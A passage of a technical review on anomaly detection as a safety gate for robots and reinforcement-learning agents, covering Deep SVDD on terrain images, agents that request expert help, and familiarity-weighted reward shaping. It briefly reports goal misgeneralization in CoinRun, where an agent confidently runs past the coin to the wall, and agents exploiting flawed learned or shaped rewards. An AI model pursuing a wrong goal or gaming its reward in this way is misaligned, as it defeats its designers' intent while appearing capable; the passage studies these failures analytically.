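Deep SVDD did much worse on images from a real four-legged robot. In *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection*, Wellhausen, Ranftl and Hutter (2020) wanted the robot to avoid ground unlike any it had walked on. Every successful footstep provides an example of safe ground, but collecting examples of dangerous ground means letting the robot fall. The researchers cut 10,000 small image patches from places where the robot had put its feet during about two and a half hours of walking through a park, a forest and farmland. They tested the detectors on patches from a search-and-rescue training site, where a person had labelled the dangerous ones.

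The camera recorded colour and depth. From the depth, Wellhausen and colleagues computed *surface normals*, the directions in which surfaces face. Both versions of Deep SVDD started from a pretrained autoencoder. The normalizing flow learned the density of the autoencoder's fixed features. These are some of the AUROCs, in per cent, averaged over ten training runs.

| Input | One-class Deep SVDD | Soft-boundary Deep SVDD | Autoencoder | Flow on fixed features |
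|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 70.6 | 60.1 | 39.0 | 64.3 |
| Depth | 78.7 | 48.9 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
| Colour and depth | 71.8 | 52.0 | 63.9 | 84.6 |
| Colour, depth and surface normals | 54.3 | 52.5 | 94.2 | 95.0 |

Adding surface normals to the input nearly solved the problem for the autoencoder and the flow, but made one-class Deep SVDD much worse. Wellhausen and colleagues give two reasons for its weakness. The method assumes that all safe ground belongs in one cluster, although grass and asphalt have little in common. Its objective also doesn't require the network to use every input, so, as in the shelf problem from the training recipe, the network can ignore the surface normals if other inputs are easier to map to the centre.

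The flow results give some support to the second explanation. When Wellhausen and colleagues let training change the features as well, the AUROC of the flow with all three kinds of input dropped from 95.0% to 46.3%. In general, they found that flows with adjustable features reached a lower training loss but detected danger less well. Training can't discard information from fixed features to make the objective easier to satisfy. Deep SVDD can't keep its features fixed, because its training consists entirely of adjusting them. An engineer with good pretrained features might do better to keep them fixed and fit a simple distance or a flow to them.

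Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 33 points for soft-boundary Deep SVDD on one combination of inputs. Without pretraining, and with colour images alone, its average AUROC was 18.6%, which means that it usually rated dangerous ground as more familiar than safe ground. Wellhausen and colleagues used the settings from the original Deep SVDD work for every method, so careful tuning might have narrowed the gap. Deep SVDD was faster than the flow, taking 4.6 milliseconds to process a full image on a small onboard computer, compared with 42.9.

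The researchers planned to turn the scores into a map from which the robot could choose its path, but they ran the tests on recorded images. With colour and depth, the flow reached a fairly good AUROC of 84.6%. But at a threshold that accepted only 5% of the dangerous patches, it also rejected 57% of the safe ones, so a robot using it would have avoided much of the safe ground.

### A slower robot as the fallback

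A gate is easier to justify when its fallback is the system engineers would otherwise have used. In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) built such a gate for a robot that has to reach a goal quickly without a map. Most planners keep the robot within the areas it has already observed, which limits its speed. Richter and Roy's robot uses a neural network to predict collisions from camera images, so it can judge actions that take it beyond those areas. An autoencoder checks whether each image is familiar. If it isn't, the robot ignores the network's prediction and returns to its cautious behaviour.

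In familiar kinds of environment, the robot travelled 50% faster than the cautious baseline. Every trip through an unfamiliar environment also produces training data. Richter explains in *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning* that the system can therefore start with no training. At first every image is unfamiliar and the robot is slow. As it learns from the images it collects, it goes faster in more kinds of places.

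With this design, a false alarm only slows the robot for a while. A missed detection is more serious because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A robot going 50% faster needs 2.25 times the distance to stop with the same brakes, so it has less room to correct a bad prediction. Richter and Roy conclude that engineers can deploy the system in arbitrary environments without worrying about whether its training was appropriate, but this depends on how reliable the autoencoder is. On Wellhausen and colleagues' colour images, an autoencoder ranked safe and dangerous ground the wrong way round more often than not. The tasks differ, and an unfamiliar corridor may be much easier to recognise than dangerous ground, but the result is a reason to test the autoencoder separately in each new setting.

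### Familiar states that still need care

All of these gates can fail in states that are familiar but difficult. A robot that threads a ring over a peg will have many examples of the moment when the ring meets the peg, yet a small error there ruins the attempt. *ThriftyDAgger* therefore brings in a human if a state is either unfamiliar or risky.

It measures unfamiliarity by how much the actions vary among several policies trained on different random samples of the demonstrations, rather than with a one-class detector. Another network estimates the chance of reaching the goal from the current state, discounted for taking longer, and the risk is one minus that estimate. The risk estimate is only reliable near the training data, so an unfamiliar state triggers a request for human help whatever its estimated risk. The human hands back control only when the robot's action is close to the human's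 and the risk is low.

Hoque and colleagues, who developed the method, tested it on the ring task in simulation and also removed each of the two signals in turn. They counted successes both without help after training and with help available:

| Method | Successes without help | Successes with help | Human actions per training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 43.6 |
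| Unfamiliarity only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 7.8 |
| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 35.1 |
| Human decides when to step in | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 20.3 |

Both signals, unfamiliarity and risk, seem to matter, but the robot that used both also received the most human teaching. People provided more than five times as many actions per successful training run as they did for the unfamiliarity-only robot, which makes those two hard to compare. The risk-only robot is a fairer comparison because it received a closer amount of teaching, and it did clearly worse. When help was available after training, the unfamiliarity-only robot did nearly as well as the robot with both signals, and the difference of two runs in twenty could easily be chance. The risk-only robot requested help only about once every three successful runs and failed in 8 of 20 runs.

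Ten people then each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game with cards. With *ThriftyDAgger*, the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session on average, against 5.1 for the best of the other methods, and the players found 33 pairs of cards instead of 21. So the robots got more done and people had more time for their own work. AUROC can't measure this benefit, which depends on when requests come as well as how many there are.

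The method also worked on a physical da Vinci robot that had to route a cable around four pegs using only camera images. After 25 demonstrations and further training with interventions, the robot succeeded in 12 of 15 runs without help and in all 15 with help. A policy trained only on demonstrations never succeeded. With a human deciding when to step in during training, the robot succeeded in 10 of 15 runs without help and all 15 with help. These results are too close to show which of the two methods is better, but the human-controlled version needs someone to watch the robot constantly.

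### Learning to recognise failure from success

Recent detectors for robot arms also learn from successful runs alone, but often for a different purpose. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* defines the problem as deciding, from everything the robot has observed and planned so far, whether the current run is failing. Such a detector may raise the alarm after the robot has missed the object it was trying to pick up. That is early enough if the robot can try again, but it would be too late for a vehicle approaching an obstacle.

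These robots' policies can further delay detection because they plan a sequence of actions from one observation and carry out the first several before observing and planning again. In this formulation, the detector receives a new observation only when the robot replans. If a robot performs ten actions a second, carries out eight before replanning, and knocks an object over just after an observation, the detector will not receive another for about 0.8 seconds. Replanning more often would shorten the delay but weaken the protection against compounding errors that Simchowitz and colleagues found in committing to several actions at a time.

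## Trials of agents that ask for help in unfamiliar states

An agent that asks for help in unfamiliar states can fail by asking too often or by asking at the wrong moments. Trials on physical robots rarely measure both, because human help is slow and expensive to collect. In a video game, another program can provide the expert's help, and researchers can repeat a test a thousand times. They can also compare the agent with one that asks equally often but at random moments, a comparison that Laskey's trials of SHIV lacked. Two studies have tested Deep SVDD in this way, and neither found a clear overall advantage over random requests.

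### An agent that learned to go right

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but not afterwards. Unlike an incompetent agent, it keeps its skills but uses them for the wrong purpose. Trinh and colleagues consider this especially dangerous because the agent looks perfectly capable until deployment.

A well-known example comes from CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through a level, avoiding monsters, to reach a coin. In the training levels the coin is always at the far right, so running to the right-hand wall earns the same reward as reaching the coin. An agent can therefore master every training level without learning anything about coins. When researchers move the coin, the agent runs past or jumps over it and continues to the wall.

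The moved coin looks like an ideal case for a one-class detector, because a coin in the middle of a level never appears in the training data and is also where the agent needs help. The detector would only have to give a higher score when the coin came into view, so that an expert could take over for a few steps. The agent's own confidence should be a poorer guide to when it needs help, because running to the right is what it has practised.

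### Measuring the value of a request

Trinh and colleagues trained two agents with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The *weak agent* trained on levels with the coin at the far right, and the *expert agent* on levels with the coin in random places. They then had the weak agent play levels with the coin in random places. Whenever it asked for help, the game carried out the expert's action for that step only. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and any other ending, such as hitting a monster or running out of time, earned nothing. They ran each experiment on 1,000 seeds, which determine the layout of the levels.

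The researchers set no penalty for asking for help, because the burden of providing it varies so much between applications. They measured the share of steps on which the agent asked and plotted the average reward against that share, which makes methods comparable even if one asks more often than another. Suppose two methods both ask on 20% of steps, and one reaches the coin in 700 levels while the other reaches it in 600. Their average rewards are 7 and 6, and the difference must come from when they asked.

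Five of the methods measured how uncertain the weak agent was about its next action. They used the probability of the most likely action, the probability of the action it sampled, the raw score behind either of those probabilities, or the entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly. The other two used Deep SVDD, trained on what the weak agent had observed in its training levels. One took the raw images, and the other took the features from the next-to-last layer of the agent's network. The thresholds for all seven methods were percentiles of their scores in the training levels.

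For the uncertainty methods, a threshold that would flag 20% of steps in the training levels also flagged nearly 20% in the test levels, and the same was true of other percentiles. The share would have risen if moving the coin had made the agent much less sure of its actions overall, so the agent was about as confident when pursuing the wrong goal as when pursuing the right one.

### Random requests did as well as Deep SVDD

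All five uncertainty methods earned more reward than the weak agent alone, even with few requests for help, and did not differ significantly from one another. But most requests came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin. A wall without a coin is unlike anything in training, because a training level would have ended there. Help at that point can still save a run of CoinRun, presumably because the expert turns back, but it would come too late in a task where passing the goal does damage.

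Deep SVDD did clearly better than the uncertainty methods when it used the agent's features, but only barely better when it used raw images. With 1,000 runs per method and success rates near 50%, chance could produce a gap of up to about 4 percentage points at any one threshold, so the small lead on raw images may not be real.

Neither version beat an agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step. Trinh and colleagues found that this random agent did significantly better than all the uncertainty methods and about as well as Deep SVDD.

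Random requests work well here because they are spread over the whole level. An agent that asks at random on 20% of steps has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of getting at least one expert action during the ten steps in which it passes the coin. At 5%, the chance is still 40%. One expert action may not be enough to collect the coin, but an agent that makes nearly all its requests at the wall gets none while passing the coin. Trinh and colleagues suspect a similar explanation.

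Deep SVDD with the agent's features also triggered requests for help throughout the level. The researchers found no correlation between these requests and the appearance of the coin in the middle, so the method probably beat the uncertainty methods for the same reason that random requests did. Without the random baseline, its better performance would have looked like evidence that the detector could detect the misplaced coin.

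### Blindness inherited from the agent's features

To find out how much a better method could gain, Trinh and colleagues trained two comparison policies directly on the test levels, with the expert available. At every step, each policy chose only whether to carry out the weak agent's action or the expert's. One policy received the image and the other received the weak agent's features. An engineer couldn't use either in practice, because training them requires having the test levels in advance, but they show what each kind of input makes possible.

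Both did far better than random requests and Deep SVDD. They even beat the expert playing alone, so in some states the weak agent's action must have been the better one. The two policies asked for help in very different places:

| Input to the comparison policy | Steps with a request, coin present | Steps with a request, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Weak agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

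The policy that received images asked for help only when the coin was present, while the policy that received features asked more than twice as often when the coin was absent as when it was present. The feature policy asked near ledges, and a sizable share of its training levels had the coin on a ledge. An expert who takes over at a ledge will therefore often reach a coin, even if the policy has no information about whether one is there.

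Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's features don't represent the coin at all. This may be because running right earned the full reward during training, so the network would have gained nothing by tracking the coin.

If this is correct, no detector that uses those features can respond to the coin, even with a better objective or more data. Work on image classifiers gives some indirect support for considering the features first. Brockmeier (2025) compared methods for detecting unfamiliar images across two kinds of network, several training methods and four datasets. Which family of methods did well depended more on the learned representation than on the design of the score alone.

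However, the evidence that the coin is missing from the features is indirect. Asking near ledges earned so much reward that the comparison policy may never have learned to use a fainter trace of the coin. Training a classifier to predict from the features whether a coin is on the screen would be a more direct test, but Trinh and colleagues don't report one. They also suggest that PPO generally fails to capture parts of the world that don't immediately affect the reward, but one game is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

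Missing features can't explain why Deep SVDD did no better with raw images. The coin's small size in the image probably contributed. The coin is also hard to flag as unfamiliar because every training level ended with one, so only its position is new. Most training images show no coin and a few show one, and the network can most easily map both kinds close to the centre by ignoring the coin, as with the shelf in the robot's training images.

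### Nineteen environments and a price for help

The same four researchers later built a much broader test, YRC-Bench, named for the problem of learning to *yield and request control*. In the journal version, *YRC-Bench*, Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) call the setting YRC-0 and stress that the agent must learn when to use an expert without having interacted with one during training. The experiments described here come from the first version, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*.

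Danesh and colleagues used 19 environments of three kinds, each with a change between training and testing:

| Kind of environment | Number | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, simple worlds made of squares | 3 | Small grids | Larger grids |
| Procgen, a collection of video games | 11 | Easy levels | Hard levels |
| CLIPort, a simulated robot arm that follows written instructions | 5 | One set of shapes and colours | New shapes and colours |

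CoinRun is one of the Procgen games, but here the test levels are harder versions of the training levels, not levels where the coin has moved. Most of the benchmark therefore tests whether an agent asks for help when a task exceeds its abilities, rather than when it has learned the wrong goal. The experts for the grids and games were agents trained on the test tasks. The expert for the robot arm was a hand-written program that follows fixed rules.

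In this benchmark, Danesh and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward for every step on which the expert acted. The penalty was a fraction α of the expert's average reward per episode divided by its average number of steps. If the expert earns 8 points in 40 steps, it earns 0.2 points per step, and with α at 0.5 each request reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. An agent that earns 7 points and asks for help on 10 steps ends with 6. With α at 1, an agent that hands over every step loses about as much as the expert earns and ends with roughly nothing. Since users will disagree about how large the penalty should be, the researchers tried six values of α and scored each method by the area under the curve of reward against α.

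This trial compared 23 methods and evaluated more than 2,600 policies. Three methods were fixed rules: always ask, never ask, or toss a fair coin at every step. A fourth asked at random, with a probability chosen to suit the task. Five used measures of the agent's confidence, similar to those in the CoinRun trial, and seven used Deep SVDD with different combinations of the image, the agent's features and its action probabilities. The last seven were *oracles*, policies trained by reinforcement learning on the test tasks with the expert available. Like the comparison policies in the CoinRun trial, they show how much reward a better method could earn.

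For methods without access to the test tasks, Danesh and colleagues chose the threshold or the probability of asking in the simulation described earlier, where a weakened agent asks the original one for help on training tasks. Ideally, the weakened agent would do as badly in the simulation as the original does on the test tasks. They accepted any weakened agent that earned at most half as much as the original did on the training tasks and at most five times as much as the original did on the test tasks. They left out environments where they couldn't meet these conditions, after finding that the simulation worked poorly in many of them. The 19 environments therefore suit the simulation, and using it elsewhere requires at least a rough idea of how badly the agent will do after deployment.

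### Confidence beat Deep SVDD in ten environments

No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Together, methods that chose their settings by simulation came first in 14, and fixed rules came first in the other five. Asking for help at random, with a well-chosen probability, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

The confidence measures did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments, with the largest gaps in the video games and the robot arm tasks. Danesh and colleagues suggest that engineers should generally prefer confidence measures, which also take less computation. They make an exception for tasks with a known mismatch between what the agent observes and what the task requires.

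This reverses the order in the CoinRun trial, where Deep SVDD beat the uncertainty methods. Much of the difference is probably due to how the environment changed in each trial. After the coin was moved, the agent confidently pursued the wrong goal, so its confidence carried little information. A harder level of the same game is more likely to make several actions look about equally good, so low confidence is a reasonable sign that the agent is struggling. Danesh and colleagues similarly say that simple measures often suffice when a change mainly affects the agent's behaviour rather than the appearance of its surroundings.

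The comparison also treats each family of methods as a whole, with five confidence measures in one and seven versions of Deep SVDD in the other. The error bars show the variation within each family. Deep SVDD with well-chosen inputs could do better than its family's average. In LavaGap, a grid world where stepping into lava is fatal, Deep SVDD with the agent's features and action probabilities was one of the two methods that came closest to the oracles.

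The oracles' results support the diagnosis from CoinRun more broadly. In 15 of the 19 environments, oracles that received the raw observation did better than those limited to the agent's features or action probabilities. The advantage was smaller in the grid worlds, where the observations are simple enough that the agent's features already contain most of the relevant information. Training an agent only to do its task doesn't usually seem to give it features from which another policy can easily work out when the agent needs help.

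On the robot arm tasks, every practical method scored well below even the worst oracle. The gap was smallest for packing boxes, where the worst oracle scored 0.83 and the best practical method 0.73. On the other four tasks, the oracles did better by 21% to 40%.

Danesh and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to the simplicity of the rules, since comparing one score with one threshold can't express a complex strategy. To test this, they replaced parts of the best practical method in each environment. Choosing its threshold on the real test tasks instead of in simulation made little difference, except in two of the games. Replacing the whole rule with an oracle's policy made a substantial difference in 10 environments. But the oracles had practised on the test tasks with the real expert, so their advantage may come from that experience as much as from more flexible rules. Training a flexible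 policy without access to the test tasks or the real expert would separate the two explanations, but they leave this for future work.

### Whether Deep SVDD got a fair trial

The benchmark's Deep SVDD detector was an untuned one. Danesh and colleagues used the version in PyOD, a software library of anomaly detectors, and left every setting at its default value. A confidence measure has nothing to tune apart from its threshold, whereas Deep SVDD depends heavily on its settings, so leaving everything alone puts it at a disadvantage. (An engineer without anomalies to test on might well do the same, which makes the result relevant all the same.)

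Some of PyOD's defaults also differ from the original method. Ruff and colleagues started from a pretrained autoencoder, but PyOD's autoencoder option is off by default. PyOD also applies a sigmoid, which keeps each of the network's outputs between 0 and 1. If the centre is an average of such outputs, each output can add at most 1 to the squared distance, so a network with 32 outputs can't score any state above 32, however unfamiliar it is.

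A more serious doubt is whether the agent asked for help in the right states. In the main text, Danesh and colleagues say that the agent hands control to the expert when a state is far from the centre. In the appendix, they say it does so when the anomaly score is *below* the threshold. In PyOD, higher scores mean more abnormal states, so an agent following the appendix's rule would ask for help in the most familiar states and act alone in the strangest ones.

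This could be a slip of the pen. The appendix discusses the confidence measures just before, and for those a low value is the right reason to ask. But the same rule appears in the code of Duo, a related software library for agents that share control with an expert. Its Deep SVDD policy calls the expert when the detector's score is below the threshold. (Duo's *Train a Coordination Policy*, a tutorial, includes a Procgen example named after the YRC problem, with a novice and an expert.)

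The rule would be correct if the detector returned scores with the opposite sign, which is possible. According to Duo's *PyOD (experimental)*, the library contains its own modified copy of PyOD. It is unclear whether this copy reverses the sign, and the benchmark's results may have come from code other than Duo's. The Deep SVDD figures remain in doubt until somebody confirms the sign in the original code.

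The published results can't settle the matter either, because a reversed gate wouldn't necessarily perform obviously badly. The candidate thresholds run from the lowest score to the highest, so the options range from hardly ever asking to nearly always asking. Even if a detector had no useful information, or ranked states backwards, the chosen threshold could still be whichever extreme performed better in simulation. The detector would then look mediocre, as Deep SVDD did in this benchmark.

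The spacing of the thresholds is uncertain too. Danesh and colleagues describe percentiles in the main text but evenly spaced values between the lowest and highest scores in the appendix. The two methods can produce very different gates. If nearly all familiar scores lie between 0 and 1 and a single one is 50, evenly spaced thresholds would be 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 50. With the correct sign, the agent would ask on practically every step at a threshold of 0, and on practically no familiar steps at any of the higher thresholds.

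The simulation creates a disadvantage specific to one-class detectors because it runs on training tasks, where the weakened agent fails from too little training rather than from unfamiliar states. A threshold that would work well on unfamiliar states can therefore look useless in the simulation. Danesh and colleagues found that choosing thresholds on the real test tasks instead made little difference, but they checked only the best method in each environment, which often wasn't Deep SVDD.

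YRC-Bench is reasonable evidence that Deep SVDD from a library can't be relied on to work without adjustment, provided the score's sign was correct, but it is weak evidence against one-class detection in general. The CoinRun trial covers only one game, but its result is harder to explain away. Trinh and colleagues state that their agent asked for help when the score was above the threshold, and they compared methods across the whole range of request rates, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain why the detector only matched random requests.

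### Novelty and the need for help

A perfect detector of unfamiliar states would still ask at some wrong moments, because the value of a request depends on something else. Write the value of asking in state s as

V(s) = (expected reward if the expert acts now) − (expected reward if the agent acts now) − (cost of the request).

The agent should ask when V(s) is positive. How common s was in the training data doesn't appear in the formula.

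In a game like CoinRun, an agent might earn 10 for collecting a coin and lose 0.1 each time it requests an expert action. Suppose it meets three situations. In the first, the coin is in an unfamiliar place, the middle of the level, and an expert action raises the chance of collecting it from 30% to 60%, so a request gains 3 − 0.1 = 2.9. In the second, the background has an unfamiliar colour that doesn't affect the agent's play. The chance is 90% whoever acts, so a request loses 0.1. In the third, the agent is at a kind of ledge it often met in training but sometimes misjudges, and an expert action raises the chance from 70% to 80%, so a request gains 0.9. An agent that asks only in unfamiliar states would ask in the first two situations and gain 2.8 in total, whereas asking in the first and third would gain 3.8.

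The real CoinRun results show the same separation. The comparison policy that used the weak agent's features did very well by asking for help near ledges, apparently without any information about the misplaced coin, the only thing that had changed. The policy that used images responded to the coin, but it asked on only 11.4% of the steps when the coin was present. A detector that flagged every such step would have asked nearly nine times as often. When the agent is heading straight for the coin or is still far from it, the expert's action may be no better than the agent's own.

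The formula also depends on the expert, but the detector's training data contain no information about the expert. In thick fog, the supervisor may be as unable as the agent to find the road, so a request would take up the supervisor's time without helping. Danesh and colleagues treat the expert as a black box whose reasoning the agent can't inspect, so the agent can't easily predict where help would be useful. *ThriftyDAgger*'s risk estimate covers familiar but difficult states, like the ledge, but it doesn't predict whether the human would do better.

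How much a request burdens the expert also depends on when the other requests come. In both studies the expert was a program that could take over for a single step and then hand back control. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that longer periods of help would be more realistic, because switching back and forth is itself a burden. An agent that asks at random on 20% of steps calls on its expert every five steps on average, which would be unbearable for a human supervisor. A person could handle the same number of requests much more easily if a detector made them in a few long stretches, even if the reward were no higher. Neither study penalized switching in its comparisons, so asking at random may compare less well with using a detector when the expert is a person.

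## What happens when the gate is used during training

The gates described so far control when the learned model is used but don't change it. Training can also use a familiarity score to lower the rewards or values that the agent learns from in unfamiliar states. A detector's mistakes are then harder to undo, because they affect the policy instead of a single decision.

None of the studies below used Deep SVDD as the gate. Their detectors include a mixture of Gaussians, a variational model, a pair of diffusion models and a group of networks whose disagreement is the score. The results therefore apply to familiarity gates in general and only indirectly to Deep SVDD.

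### Why training finds the errors

Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn a function Q(s, a), the future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. They train it toward the target

r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward received, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The maximum causes trouble. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the network's estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero, but the largest of the ten estimates is about 1.5 on average, so the target is too high. The next update builds on that target. If the same thing happened at every step with a discount factor of 0.99, the overestimate would approach 150.

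An agent that can act in its environment can try an overrated action, receive less reward than predicted and lower its estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent can't try the action, so the error remains. Errors also tend to be largest where data are scarce, so the action with the highest estimate is often an unfamiliar one.

Learned rewards can also be wrong in unfamiliar states. *Rank2Reward* (2024) describes a reward function trained on videos of an expert. The function may assign far too high a reward to states that the expert never visited, and a policy trained to maximise that reward will seek out those states.

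A familiarity weight, as in the soft gate, can pull confident predictions on unfamiliar states down toward a default value, provided the default is low for that task.

### Shaping rewards without changing the best policy

If a robot receives a reward only when it finishes its task, it may wander for a very long time before it learns anything. *Reward shaping* adds a bonus for progress, but a careless bonus can teach the wrong behavior. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a football-playing agent rewarded for touching the ball learns to touch it over and over instead of trying to win.

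Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one form of bonus is safe. Choose any function of state Φ(s), called a *potential*, and pay the discounted change in it:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is safe because the discounted bonuses over a whole run add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the run began. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on, so all the other terms cancel. Koprulu, Li and colleagues (2024) give the same argument for single actions in *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis*. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, so the order of the actions doesn't change. For example, if the potential is 4, actions worth 9 and 7 become worth 5 and 3.

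Multiplying the potential by a fixed familiarity weight w(s) gives w(s)Φ(s), which is still a function of state and therefore also a potential. The guarantee therefore holds for any detector, even one with a complete density inversion.

The weight has to multiply the potential and not the bonus. Let Φ be 0 at state A and 10 at state B, with weights of 1 at A and 0.5 at B, and ignore discounting. If the weight of the state that the agent is leaving multiplies the bonus, going from A to B pays 10 and going back costs 5. The agent can make 5 on every round trip, like the footballer. If the weight multiplies the potential, B has a potential of 5, the trip out pays 5 and the trip back costs 5. (*Reinforcement Learning* also describes a method that weights the bonus itself. That may be useful for other reasons, but a familiarity score used in this way loses the guarantee.)

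*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that, in tasks that end, the guarantee requires the potential to be zero in every final state. Otherwise the last term doesn't cancel, and the agent can gain extra reward by choosing where to stop. The paper also states that the guarantee still holds if the potential changes during training, which would let an engineer refit the detector as new data come in.

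The guarantee covers which policy is best, not how long the agent takes to find it. For an agent that stores its values in a table, shaping is equivalent to using Φ as the initial value function. Suppose a familiar state has a potential of 5 and an unfamiliar state next to it has a spurious potential of 50. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving to the unfamiliar state adds a bonus of 44.5 to the reward. Later steps cancel this bonus, but the agent may need many visits to learn that. A low familiarity weight prevents most of these visits.

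Koprulu and colleagues set their potential to zero wherever a state is too far from every demonstration. Early in training, they also shorten the agent's horizon by giving it a smaller discount factor than the one in the bonus, so that it follows the potential more closely. With a discount factor of zero, the agent only tries to move to states with higher potential, and its performance is only as good as the potential until they raise the factor.

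### Pulling unfamiliar values toward zero

In *Reinforcement learning with Demonstrations from Mismatched Task under Sparse Reward*, Guo, Gao and colleagues (2022) wanted a robot arm to insert pegs into holes of new shapes, using demonstrations for only one shape. They trained a value network on 40 demonstrations of 50 steps each and used its output as the potential for the new tasks. Such a network can return almost anything for states far from the demonstrations, so in each training step they also sampled random states from the whole state space and trained the network's values for those states toward zero.

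No separate detector is involved, but the mathematics produces a gate all the same. Suppose a state has density p_D in the demonstrations and p_S among the random states, its demonstrated value is V, and λ is the weight on the random states. If the network can fit each state freely, the value that minimises the loss is

V · p_D / (p_D + λp_S).

This is a soft gate with a default of zero. With λ = 1, a state nine times as common in the demonstrations as among the random states keeps 90% of its value, and a state nine times as common among the random states keeps 10%. The weight depends on a ratio of two densities, so it avoids Le Lan and Dinh's objection to plain density, but it requires choosing a background distribution.

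Guo and colleagues' second change was to compute the demonstrated values with one discount factor and the bonus with a larger one, for example 0.95 and 0.99. If the next state on a demonstration has a value of 0.5, the current one has a value of 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, and the bonus for following the demonstration is 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.475 = 0.02. With equal factors, the bonus would be zero. Leaving the demonstration for a region where the value is zero gives a bonus of −0.475.

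In simulation, their method outperformed eight other algorithms on all four new hole shapes. The strongest rival replayed the same demonstrations but used no shaping. It did about as well as their method when the new task was close to the old one, but fell behind as the hole's shape changed and its position became more uncertain. In a test with one of the shapes, the agent learned more slowly when the researchers left out either the zero targets or the larger discount factor, so the zero targets seem to help beyond what the larger discount factor does. On a real arm, the policies succeeded in at least 23 of 25 attempts with each shape.

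Random sampling works best when the state is a short list of numbers. With camera images, random states would be noise, and training on noise did little to lower the confidence of Hein and colleagues' classifier on other kinds of unfamiliar image.

### A kitchen robot with and without a correction

Chang, Gupta and Gupta (2022), in *Learning Value Functions from Undirected State-Only Experience*, learned values from recordings that show states and rewards but not actions. They too used the values as a potential. One of their tests was a simulated kitchen where a robot arm has to open a microwave, and there they compared three versions:

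1. No correction.
2. A density model. They fitted a mixture of two Gaussians to the positions of the robot's hand, and set the value to zero wherever the mixture gave a probability below 1%. This is a hard gate.
3. A different form for the value, V(s) = 1 − ‖φ(s)‖, where φ is a neural network. The value can't exceed 1, and it is high only where the network's output is close to zero.

Every learning method tested did poorly on the task without a correction, but with either correction the robot solved it consistently over five random seeds.

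That is good evidence that something has to restrain the values in unfamiliar states, but weaker evidence that a detector is needed to do it. The mixture covers only the hand's position, so it can't flag an unfamiliar kettle or door angle. A hand-drawn box around the microwave might have worked as well, but nobody tried one.

The shaping formula probably made the problem worse. Chang and colleagues used V(s′) − V(s) instead of the standard γV(s′) − V(s), where γ is the discount factor. For an agent that discounts later rewards, their bonuses add up to −V(s₀) plus (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of the values of all later states, so the agent is rewarded for being in high-value states. If it moves from a state valued at 5 to one wrongly valued at 50 and stays there, its bonuses total 45. Chang and colleagues warn that the best policy under their shaped reward may seek out such states. The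 standard formula would have ruled this out.

Of the methods in these studies, the third version is the most similar to Deep SVDD, since ‖φ(s)‖ is the distance from a centre at the origin. Training differs in that the network has to put each state at a distance that matches its value, with only states near the goal at the centre, which rules out collapse. But the correction relies on unfamiliar states landing far from the centre, and Chang and colleagues support this only by arguing that random outputs are unlikely to be near zero. A ReLU network without biases, for instance, would give the all-zero state the highest possible value, however unfamiliar that state was.

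### Pessimism about unfamiliar states

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning first worried about unfamiliar actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a well-known method, lowers the values of actions that the policy prefers and raises those of actions in the dataset. This doesn't help much in an unfamiliar state, for which the dataset contains no actions.

Unfamiliar states are hard to avoid. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2022) point out in *State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a standard dataset for a simulated running robot has a million samples but only about 1,000 starting states, each a list of 17 numbers. A new run will almost certainly start in a state slightly different from all of these, and the deviation can then grow.

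Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with the Unknown*, extended pessimism to states. Their method, PessORL, trains several networks to predict the next state and uses their disagreement as the anomaly score. It then adds a penalty to CQL's training objective:

ε · ( log Σ ζ(s) exp V(s) − average of V over the data ).

Here ζ(s) is the state's share of the total disagreement among a set of sampled states, and ε sets the strength. The first term pushes values down, and the second pushes them back up at familiar states. Because of the exponential, nearly all the downward push goes to states with high values. If one state has 90% of the disagreement and a value of 0, and another has 10% and a value of 10, the second receives over 99.9% of the push. This is sensible, since a low value doesn't lead the policy toward an unfamiliar state.

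Li and colleagues proved that the learned values stay below the true ones if ε is small enough relative to CQL's own penalty, and that values are lower on average in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones if ε is large enough. An ε that meets one condition may fail the other. The first result also ignores sampling error. When that error is included, the guarantee covers only the states and actions in the dataset.

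They tested PessORL on D4RL, a collection of logged data from simulated robots, where a score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert. "Medium" data come from a half-trained policy. Behaviour cloning simply imitates the data. These are some of the scores:

| Dataset | Behaviour cloning | CQL | PessORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper, medium | 29.7 | 63.0 | 76.4 |
| Two-legged walker, medium | 13.1 | 70.7 | 76.0 |
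| Half-cheetah, medium | 35.8 | 48.7 | 49.2 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 94.2 | 80.2 | 71.3 |
| Four-legged ant, expert | 73.6 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

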